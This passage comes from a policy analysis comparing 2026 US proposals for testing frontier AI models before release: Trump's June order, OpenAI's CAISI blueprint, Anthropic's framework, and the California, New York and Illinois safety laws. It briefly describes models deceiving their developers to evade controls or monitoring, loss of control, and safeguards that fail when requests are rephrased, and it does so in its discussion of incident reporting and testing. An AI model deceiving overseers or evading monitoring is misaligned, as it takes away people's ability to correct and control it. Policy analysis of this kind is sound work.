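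Events in June 2026 suggest that secrecy matters more in this choice than whether the tester is a civilian agency. That month the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and told the company to shut out foreign users, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Sy and Hudgins call the move unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. A civilian department can evidently be as coercive as a military one when it has the right powers. OpenAI's plan might bring the tester closer to those powers, because the CAISI director could report directly to the Commerce Secretary. Mowshowitz, who also prefers CAISI to the NSA, doubts that the choice of tester would matter in an emergency. He argues that if a result is alarming enough, the president and the security agencies will act whether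 or not a statute authorizes them to.

Another problem is that the NSA is part of the defense department. SAN reports that the department blacklisted Anthropic in February after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The NSA now decides which of Anthropic's models count as dangerous. It also spies on foreign networks, so a model that is good at breaking into computers is useful to it as well as worrying. The order partly addresses these problems by making access subject to confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements, but it lets the agencies set the terms.

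The security agencies' advantage is that they know which software flaws foreign hackers are exploiting and which systems the government most needs to protect, and much of this will never be public. For chemical, biological and nuclear tests, IFP expects CAISI to rely on the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. OpenAI accepts the point, so its list includes classified computing and borrowed experts. It wants those agencies to contribute to evaluations that CAISI coordinates, whereas under the order, the NSA, the Treasury and CISA design the system and only consult Commerce.

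Axios asked about CAISI's absence for its article *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*. White House spokesperson Liz Huston replied that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success", which leaves open whether CAISI has any role. The Commerce Department declined to answer. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the center's role was "being reduced or simply redefined".

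There is some evidence for "redefined". The center's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, and of coordinating with the defense department and the intelligence agencies. This suggests that CAISI does the unclassified testing and the NSA does the classified testing, which is close to what Budd asked for. That division would be sensible if it were written down, but the June order doesn't include it, so a company with a new model could face two federal testers who disagree, with no rule for which one prevails.

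OpenAI's version also has a drawback, because as CAISI uses more classified material, its tests become less like the open ones Ball recommends. The blueprint partly addresses this by requiring developers to publish the findings and their response, but a company that may not see how the testers reached a finding will struggle to contest it, whichever agency ran the test.

### Testers who depend on the companies they test

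A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. CAISI would be at risk of capture because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Under OpenAI's plan, for example, developers would help the center design its measures of RSI. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable, but asks for published methods, independent validation and a public body that makes the final decision on the text. She warns that without these, CAISI would lend the government's authority to "what is effectively industry preference", and that this would be worse than a more modest agency.

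CAISI already builds tests with a private partner. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from a research agreement it had announced with CAISI in February 2025. DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. It measures how much a model helps a novice and whether its safeguards respond sensibly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 frontier models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

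The arrangement has some of the protections Khan wants. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions away from the models so that developers couldn't train on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government must analyze the results and make the decisions. But Scale builds tests for private clients and hopes to repeat the exercise in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in how the government tests AI. The first benchmark arrived 20 months after the partnership was announced, and models change a great deal in that time.

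Hiring raises the same problem. Khan considers a revolving door between CAISI and the labs "close to unavoidable", and notes that the blueprint proposes no recusal rules, conflict-of-interest barriers or cooling-off periods. The blueprint's tours of duty make such rules more necessary, because a researcher who expects to return to a lab in a year or two has a reason not to offend it. A complete ban on former lab employees would leave CAISI without the skills it needs, so narrower safeguards are more useful. A tester from OpenAI, for example, could work on every company's models except OpenAI's. Past employment can also cause political trouble. Mitchell reports that in April 2026 the administration dropped a plan to have a former Anthropic researcher direct CAISI. By early May, Chris Fall was director.

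Outside funding could also give AI labs influence over CAISI. IFP supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and joint projects at CAISI. IFP says Congress would still have to fund the core work. But if CAISI relied on the labs for its fellows' salaries, it would find it awkward to publish a harsh report about those labs.

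Private assessors would carry out the periodic assessments that OpenAI wants in addition to the release test, and they would have the most direct conflict of interest. CAISI would write the standards and certify the assessors. Because few assessors exist, it would also give grants to new ones. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper".

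Khan explains that the model for this is FedRAMP, which checks cloud services before federal agencies use them. FedRAMP relies on accredited private firms because there are too many services for the government to assess itself. Frontier AI has only about five developers, so Khan asks why the government shouldn't assess them directly. That might be quicker than building a new industry. It would also keep the work close to the classified data and avoid using an assessor paid by the company it is judging.

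Khan's argument is the stronger one for the next few years. Five companies are few enough for one well-funded office, and CAISI would need much the same skills to judge an assessor's competence as to do the assessment itself. But the number of companies understates the work, because each has many model versions and some powerful models that it uses only internally. Khan accepts that a mixture may make sense as the volume grows. Private firms can also pay salaries that CAISI can't. If Congress wants to use private firms, it could have CAISI assign an assessor to each developer and change the pairings regularly, so that no assessor depends on pleasing one client.

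## Testing a model before release without power to stop it

Suppose federal testers find that a new model can break into most hospital networks, and that its safeguards fail when a user rephrases a request. Neither Trump's plan nor OpenAI's would let the testers stop the release. The developer would decide, but only OpenAI's plan would require it to submit the model for testing and explain its decision publicly.

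### A release under the June order

A company might want to give a new model to a few banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The whole procedure is optional, but while the model is still in development, the company may ask the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model. If the NSA decides that it does, the company may give federal agencies access from as early as 1 September. The company and the agencies can also choose the banks and utilities together. These trusted partners then have a month to start fixing their systems before the public gets the model. The text in the Federal Register sets a maximum for the agencies' period of access but no minimum for the partners' head start, so the company could cut that month to a day.

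The order doesn't require the agencies to finish a test within their 30 days, write up their findings or recommend changes. It also doesn't cover what happens on 1 October if they are still testing, or if they have found a flaw that the company disputes. What happens then is "anybody's guess", according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer could apparently override the government's concerns, but it would risk legal and financial trouble.

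The order's sentence ruling out licensing is also narrow. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so officials can't read such a power into the testing scheme. They can still use their powers under other laws, which the order's closing provisions leave intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

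### A release under the blueprint

Under OpenAI's plan, the same company would have to let CAISI test the model once Congress had passed the law and CAISI was ready. A time limit would start when the company handed over the model. OpenAI wants Congress to set that limit in the statute but doesn't suggest how long it should be. During CAISI's testing, the company could also show the model to outside researchers and testing partners.

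CAISI might then recommend that the company block certain hacking requests, or offer the model only to vetted customers for the first two months. The company could accept all, some or none of these recommendations. In OpenAI's words, CAISI's job is "not to approve or block deployments". The company would have to publish the findings and how it responded to them. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or any other resource, the company could release the model without penalty.

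OpenAI leaves open whether the developer must publish before the release or may wait until afterwards. A warning two weeks before launch gives customers and members of Congress time to object while the developer can still delay the release. Congress would also have to decide how much the developer may leave out. A full account of how the testers got past the safeguards would show criminals how to do the same, so some cuts make sense, but someone other than the developer should check them.

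The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed a larger gap. The blueprint doesn't make clear what should happen if the tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to release. It does say elsewhere that companies should "implement appropriate safeguards" and face enforceable consequences if they fail in their safety obligations. A company that ignored CAISI's advice might therefore comply with the testing rule and still break the rule on safeguards. OpenAI doesn't connect the two rules. If Congress did, a CAISI finding could become evidence against the company in court, and companies would have a financial reason to follow even a nonbinding recommendation.

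### What "mandatory" meant in the news reports

Politico reported that OpenAI wanted "mandatory evaluations". A day later, in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (The Next Web, 2026), Stanciuc described Altman's visit to Washington as in effect an argument for keeping the government's review voluntary. The two accounts are compatible because each covers only part of the procedure. A law can require a developer to have a model tested without requiring it to act on the result, and can set a separate rule for results that come late. In much of Europe, for example, people selling a house must first get an energy rating, but they may still sell if the rating is poor.

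Politico was right that OpenAI wanted the test to be compulsory, but Altman objected to a binding result. According to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, companies that already test their models with the Commerce Department don't have to change anything afterwards, and Altman wanted to keep it that way. Stanciuc is therefore right that Altman opposed a compulsory license but wrong about the review, because OpenAI had published its request for a compulsory review the day before the article appeared.

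A similar confusion came up in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the company's requests, but Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) mentions such a gate only as OpenAI's own practice.

### Altman's case against approvals

In 2023, Altman proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). By May 2025, he was telling senators that a duty to vet models before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Tech Policy Press. In the blueprint, OpenAI now accepts compulsory vetting but not licensing.

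Part of the reason is commercial, since an approval requirement could delay a launch indefinitely or force changes to a product, and both cost money. Publicly, OpenAI argues for "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a version, watches how people use and misuse it, and corrects the next one. Requiring a permit for every version would delay those corrections. OpenAI also thinks the government should first learn to test well, so Altman asked Congress for more testing money at the Commerce Department and, according to a Reuters story in The Star, for more scientists who know about cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

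OpenAI argues that no single company should set the speed at which AI advances. Yet releasing a powerful new model surely affects that speed, and OpenAI would leave the decision to the lab that built it. The charitable reading is that compulsory tests would give Congress the facts it needs to write stricter rules later. Lehane's remark in June that it was too soon to discuss an approval requirement fits that reading, but OpenAI proposes no date or event that would make Congress revisit the question.

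### Anthropic's proposal to block releases

Anthropic published a competing plan eight days after the date on OpenAI's paper. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models with airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wants the government to have models tested, and he wants their release "blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards.

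The details are in a longer document, the Advanced AI Framework, in which Anthropic (2026) applies the rules to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to bring in at least one independent evaluator, which would publish its own review of the company's risk reports. A government agency would then read all of this. It could act in four situations:

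- The company hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome.
- The evaluator got too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards switched on. The risk must come from biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, or automated research that makes one of these worse.

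The agency could seek a fine, or a ban on the company's new models until the company fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these as options and accepts that Congress might begin with something lighter.

It also suggests ways to restrain the agency. Officials might have to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or a provisional order when a catastrophe seems imminent. A provisional order would lapse if no court upheld it in time. Officials could act only on one of the four listed grounds, not on their own opinion of a model's risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike.

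Anthropic's framework is less like aviation regulation than Amodei's comparison suggests because it has no waiting period, whereas an airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. A company would publish its main report on a new model, called a system card, when it deploys the model for general use. The agency might learn of a danger that day, so in practice it could need the power to reverse a release more often than the power to prevent one.

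| | June order | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer have the model tested? | No | Yes, by CAISI, once CAISI is ready | Yes, by an independent evaluator |
| Can a bad result stop a release? | Not under the order, though officials keep their powers under other laws | No. CAISI recommends and the developer decides | Yes, if Congress takes up that option, perhaps only through a court |
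| What if time runs out? | The order has no rule | The developer may release without penalty | A rushed evaluation gives the agency grounds to act |
| Who sees the findings? | Officials and, "as appropriate", developers and researchers | The public | The public, apart from confidential details |

### Four models and two test teams

This example uses invented numbers to show the effects of OpenAI's rule for missed deadlines. Four companies submit models on the same day. CAISI has two test teams, each of which needs 30 days per model, and Congress has set a 45-day deadline.

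The teams test models A and B first and finish on day 30. They then start on C and D, which would take until day 60. The deadline passes on day 45, when those tests are half done, and the makers of C and D may release them. If they do, two of the four models reach the public without a finished test, although everyone has followed the law.

Congress or CAISI could change this in several ways:

| Change | Models with a finished test at release | Longest wait |
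|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | 45 days |
| A third team | 3 of 4 | 45 days |
| Four teams | 4 of 4 | 30 days |
| Two teams, but each test takes 22 days | 4 of 4 | 44 days |
| Two teams and a single 15-day extension | 4 of 4 | 60 days |

Doubling the staff gives the best result but costs the most. Faster tests would do nearly as well if the testers could save eight days without missing anything, which would be hard to confirm. The extension needs no new staff, and its only drawback is a 15-day delay for two companies.

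CAISI would do better to start with the two models that look most dangerous than to split its teams across all four at once. If it split them, each test would run at half speed and take 60 days, so CAISI would have no finished result on day 45. The blueprint doesn't set an order, so CAISI could presumably choose one.

CAISI could also keep testing C and D after their release and report on day 60. OpenAI doesn't propose this, but it would take few extra resources. If C's developer runs the model on its own servers, it can still tighten the safeguards two weeks late. If D is an open model, people will have downloaded copies by then, and the report would come too late to do much good.

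The June order would produce a similar result sooner with the same two teams. The agencies would finish A and B on day 30, but the access period for C and D would end that same day, before the agencies had started on them. Under Anthropic's framework, the companies could use different evaluators and might avoid a single queue, although there aren't many qualified evaluators. A company that launched on day 45 with half an evaluation would risk the agency treating the missing half as a violation.

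### What a late test or an ignored warning could cost

Khan thinks the soundness of OpenAI's whole plan depends on the missed-deadline rule. She writes that the regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". A slow regulator delays the release of most dangerous products, but here the model would be released untested. She suggests either giving CAISI enough money to keep up or changing what happens at the deadline, for example by allowing a time-limited extension.

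OpenAI partly addresses this problem by having the requirement begin only when CAISI has enough staff and equipment, so shortages should be rare. They could still occur if testers left for better-paid jobs, Congress cut the budget, or a six-week government shutdown used up 42 days of a 45-day deadline. A developer that expected a bad result could also exploit the deadline by submitting its model in the same week as three others, or by being slow to give CAISI the access it needs. OpenAI doesn't specify when the countdown to the deadline starts, so Congress should probably start it only when the testers have everything they asked for.

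A harder problem arises when the tests are finished but the company ignores their warnings. Khan thinks that for most risks, public disclosure before the harm and legal liability after it are workable together. If CAISI reports that a model writes convincing scam emails, banks can warn their customers, and a court can later award damages. Neither disclosure nor liability helps much if the model has enabled an epidemic. Khan describes CAISI's role in such a case as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.)

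CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) quotes two industry analysts who disagree in a similar way. Shreeya Deshpande of Everest Group sees the plan as a "credible middle path" between voluntary commitments and licensing, if CAISI is competent and enforcement is strong. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research expects the plan to produce evidence that makes developers "more legible", but perhaps no more accountable.

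The most persuasive reason for leaving out a veto is distrust of whoever would hold it. Critics of a licensing system feared that the Trump administration would refuse models whose output it considered "woke", or trade approvals for favors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Khan also sees a real benefit in having no single government censor who could block a company's release. The worry applies to a civilian tester too. By November, CAISI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), so a veto given to CAISI might in practice have belonged to the president.

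The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February, which gave the company more reason than most to fear a hostile government. It still asked for the government to have the power to block releases. Its proposal relies on judges and a fixed list of violations to restrain officials. Those limits would make favoritism harder, but a judge might have only a few days to weigh technical evidence that experts dispute.

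A veto would also make a shortage of testers more harmful, which supports OpenAI's view that capacity should come first. If six models arrived every 60 days instead of four, and none could be released without approval, the two teams could still finish only four in that time. The last pair in the first group would wait 90 days, the last pair in the second group would wait 120, and the last pair in the sixth group, which would arrive ten months after the first, would wait 240. Companies would press the testers to test less thoroughly, and a future Congress might repeal the requirement. A single 15-day extension without a veto wouldn't solve a permanent shortage either, because two models in every group would still be released untested. A third team would be enough to test all six within the extended limit.

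This is a good argument for hiring testers before creating a veto, but a weaker one against ever having a veto. It doesn't support releasing a model automatically at the deadline.

Mowshowitz is less troubled by the lack of a veto. He thinks it is hard to oppose a test that has a deadline and can't block a release, and that such a test would help the labs. He expects officials to act on a frightening result anyway, and he thinks the major labs would respond to it without being forced to.

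Events in the following weeks partly supported his view. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic although Congress had never passed a law on testing models before release. Quieter pressure worked on OpenAI. The company planned a limited rollout of its next model after officials asked for one, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials.

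But the action against Anthropic was a poor substitute for a planned procedure. The Brennan Center notes that a tip from another company apparently prompted it, before the government could have set up its classified tests. The directive shut out only foreign users, so it didn't protect against criminals in the United States. The department withdrew it less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the reversal as part of a volatile approach to controlling AI. Anthropic evidently doesn't think such improvised measures are enough, since its summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asks for a power to block releases "beyond what exists in current law".

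Mowshowitz's argument also assumes the test is finished. Officials can't respond to an alarming result they don't yet have, and in the invented example they would have no result for C or D when those models came out. His reply therefore works better against the objection that CAISI has no veto than against the objection that its deadline favors release. A short extension would solve most of the deadline problem, and because it would end on a fixed date, no official could use it to block a model permanently.

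## Duties on companies and agencies beyond the release test

A release test examines one model at one moment, but OpenAI also wants Congress to give the companies that build frontier models seven continuing duties. They would have to evaluate and reduce severe risks, publish their safety rules and reports, hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents, secure the weights of unreleased models (the numbers produced by training that make a model work), protect whistleblowers, and face penalties if they fail to comply. The June order contains none of these duties. OpenAI based its list on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

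### Three laws from one template

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The wording is almost identical in AGORA's unofficial copy of the California statute, *California SB 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended RAISE; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

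The laws also share a definition of "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. Congress would have to add recursive self-improvement to this definition to use it for the blueprint's "severe risk".

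OpenAI wrote that the three laws show "a meaningful consensus". On 2 June 2026, the date on the blueprint, only California's was in force. New York's governor had signed RAISE, but it would not take effect until 2027. The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the governor signed it in July. Under the dates in the statutes, California's was still the only law in force in December.

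| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety framework and audit in 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
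| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds "the same core regulatory template" in all three states, while another law firm's paper, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions fit, because the three laws share definitions but differ on several duties. New York and Illinois, for example, forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts and paid a share of the state's costs, while California has no such rule.

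Audits are the biggest exception to the consensus. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed them among the core elements on which states should keep aligning, "as California, New York, and Illinois have". But only Illinois requires them, according to the same article. Earlier drafts of RAISE included audits and whistleblower protection, but the final version omits both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, links the weaker text to pressure from the technology industry. The consensus therefore exists partly because New York cut its bill down to something like California's.

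The laws could also diverge again, because RAISE lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write further rules and consider extra reporting requirements without a new vote in the legislature.

### Safety rules that companies write for themselves

California's law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", but sets no safety standard of its own. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. The company chooses its own rules on each of these points. For example, if an engineer copies weights alone, the company has broken the law if its framework requires two people to approve any copying, but not if the framework requires only a password. New York and Illinois take the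 same approach.

OpenAI's version is stricter as written because it would directly require companies to evaluate five dangers, apply "appropriate safeguards" and protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. But unless Congress or an agency defines "appropriate", each company will again decide for itself. The duty to evaluate could start at once for cyber and biological risks, which the large labs already test for. For loss of control and recursive self-improvement, it could begin as a duty to report.

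Khan calls disclosure the most "build-ready" item in the blueprint because the labs' own reports and California's law already provide templates. The state laws require a developer to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, and a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. Khan worries that the lab writes the rules, writes the report and decides what to redact. She suggests that companies file an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator and that someone settle disputes over redactions. California requires companies to keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't require them to file it.

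Khan also doubts that an audit would solve this problem, since the auditor would check only whether the lab had followed its own framework. That is too pessimistic about the Illinois law, whose auditors see the unredacted documents and check compliance with a whole section of the statute. That section allows only redactions "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. An auditor could therefore report a company for hiding an embarrassing result, but would have no grounds to fault a weak framework that the company had followed.

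The Illinois audits begin in 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Khan writes that a pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today". This objection is stronger against technical testing than against the Illinois audit. Much of that audit is ordinary compliance work, such as checking whether the company held the reviews it promised and who signed them. An accounting firm could do that by hiring a few AI specialists, which the law permits. A federal audit duty would need a year or two of notice, but it wouldn't have to wait for CAISI to certify a new industry of technical assessors.

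### Deciding what counts as an incident

Under the state laws, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

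These conditions are so demanding that none of the three laws would require a report if foreign spies copied a lab's best model and nobody was hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would count as a loss of control only if it injured someone. OpenAI's broader rule would require companies to report any unauthorized access to sensitive weights, as well as "dangerous model behavior", but only for incidents "involving deployed models". The state laws also apply to models in internal use, where a lab may see the first signs of trouble. Congress could take the broader rule on theft from OpenAI and the coverage of internal use from the states.

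Khan also notes that a developer can't see what people do with their copies of an open model, so it may never learn of an incident. The state laws partly address this by letting members of the public report incidents too. For example, a hospital that traced an attack to an open model could report it to the state directly.

The states set different reporting deadlines. If a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that its model has been deceiving it in the way the laws describe, it must report to New York and Illinois by 4 March but has until 16 March to tell California. California and New York may accept an equivalent federal reporting duty in place of their own. Illinois would do so only if the federal law also required independent audits.

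The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act shows how long rulemaking can take after a law is signed. Signed on 15 March 2022, the Act gave CISA two years to propose rules and another 18 months to finish them, which set a deadline of fall 2025 (Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA missed that deadline. In June 2026, more than two years after publishing its proposal, it was still gathering opinions at town halls (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). It sent a final rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The rule was still there on 10 November, more than four and a half years after the Act was signed (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

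CISA's cyber incident reporting rule would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial attack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Those limits didn't hold up the rule, but Paubox described its scope as still open in October. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security also contributed to the delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

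Khan sees this as a warning for AI, but Congress could avoid most of the delay. A frontier AI law would cover a handful of companies, while the cyber law covers large parts of the economy. Congress could also write the states' four incidents into the statute, so that reporting could begin while an agency worked on a broader definition.

### Whistleblowers, fines and lawsuits

Whistleblower protection could also start immediately. Khan points to two financial laws, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, and to California's SB 53 as templates. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have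 dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The weakness of the California rules is that they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who came across a hidden test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois has a similar rule but also added violations of SB 315 to its general Whistleblower Act, which protects any employee who reports one in good faith. OpenAI wants protection for "employees" without limiting it by job, so Illinois is the better model for Congress.

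OpenAI doesn't propose an amount for fines. The fines in the state laws apply only to large developers and are small for companies of that size, since $1 million is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". A start-up that trained a model above the computing threshold and concealed an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

A lawsuit after a disaster could cost far more, so a company has more to gain from a safe harbor, a rule that shields it from liability if it has taken certain steps. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, shows how broad a safe harbor can be. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website. A company that caused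 such harm through carelessness could therefore owe its victims nothing.

OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", but that doesn't rule out partial ones. Khan calls OpenAI's position "a stance rather than a standard", because it doesn't settle how careful a developer must be, who may sue, or whether obeying the federal rules would protect a company in court. Under the three state laws, only the attorney general can sue for the fines, but each law preserves people's existing rights under other laws, such as the right to sue for negligence. Congress could copy that provision as a simple starting point. It would work immediately, though courts would still need years to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier lab.

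### Duties on the government

OpenAI also wants federal agencies to ban frontier AI systems from government devices unless the systems have undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". In sensitive settings, agencies couldn't buy products that rely on an unevaluated model, such as a document-search tool built on one.

The ban would partly make up for OpenAI's rule on missed deadlines. Federal agencies couldn't use a model that its developer had released untested, even though the public could, so a developer that wanted government customers would have a reason to let CAISI finish testing. But the model only has to be evaluated, not pass, so an agency could still buy one that CAISI had found dangerous.

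Khan considers the ban one of the more enforceable ideas in the blueprint, since the government controls its own purchases and needs no new authority. Trump could have included it in the June order, but the order as printed in the Federal Register instead directs CISA to help agencies, hospitals and banks get access to covered frontier models "where appropriate", without requiring anyone to test the safeguards first. Khan's reservations are that no recognized evaluation exists yet and that agencies might end up buying from a short list of incumbents. Such a list would mainly affect small firms that build products on another company's frontier model, because the ban wouldn't cover less capable models.

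OpenAI asks the government to tighten export controls on advanced chips and close "known loopholes", which it doesn't name. These controls apply to hardware, unlike the ones the Commerce Department put on two Anthropic models in June. OpenAI argues that a lead in computing would let the United States test and govern frontier systems when national security demands it. Tighter controls would also hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already handles this work, so Khan thinks the proposal would be easy to carry out but would add little. The June order doesn't mention chips.

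The two plans are closest on defense. Both would give hospitals, utilities and other operators of critical systems better tools against cyberattack. OpenAI would add "rapid response systems" and defenses against biological threats. The order directs the budget office to look for money in existing grant programs, but neither plan specifies an amount. OpenAI wants defensive capabilities to "scale faster than offensive capabilities", but Khan points out that nobody has a way to measure this and that attackers may advance faster in parts of biology.

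### Letting rival labs share safety information

OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share threat intelligence, evaluation methods, lessons from incidents and best practices. Khan writes that this is a request for protection from antitrust law. That law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, and a private exchange of sensitive information can be evidence of such an agreement. A lab's lawyers may therefore advise it not to talk with a rival, even when the conversation would make both companies' models safer.

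How much protection the labs deserve depends on what they share. Suppose one lab finds that a criminal group is using its model to write malware and sends the other labs the group's internet addresses. All the labs can then block the group, and competition hardly changes. But suppose five labs choose a hacking test together and agree to wait a month before releasing any model that scores above 70%. The public might be safer, but the labs would also have agreed on when to launch their products, and a slower lab would gain a month to catch up.

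Existing law supports the malware case much better than the agreement on releases. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats with the government, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data…*. Khan explains that such protections typically cover "indicators of compromise", narrow technical facts such as the address of an attacker's server. These protections are a weak precedent for sharing evaluation methods and best practices, where the antitrust risk is greatest.

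Even the narrow protection has been unreliable. The 2015 law expired on 1 October 2025, and in November Congress extended it only until 30 January 2026. A year later, Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators were asking for another ten years. The clearinghouse in the June order may help labs exchange information about software flaws, but the order does not protect them from antitrust suits.

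Khan wants any new protection to be narrow, and wants the antitrust agencies to weigh its effect on competition first. Congress could let labs share threat data and incident reports, but not prices, release dates or limits on capability. Each lab can already publish its test methods without an agreement with its rivals. If officials want every lab to delay a release when a model reaches a certain score, Congress can require it by law, so the labs won't need to agree on it among themselves.

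## Replacing state AI laws with one federal law

OpenAI wants its proposed federal law to replace state AI laws. Otherwise, frontier developers would have similar duties under federal law and under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trump also wants a single national rule, but his June order, as printed in the Federal Register, has no clause preempting state laws. State laws therefore remain enforceable until a court or Congress displaces them, as the law firm Lathrop GPM told its clients. Trump's position on state laws appears in a December 2025 executive order, March 2026 recommendations to Congress, and reports of the talks that followed in June.

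### Reverse federalism step by step

OpenAI's plan has four steps:

1. States pass frontier safety laws and keep them similar to one another. OpenAI thinks they have agreed on enough for Congress to act now.
2. Congress turns the shared rules into federal law.
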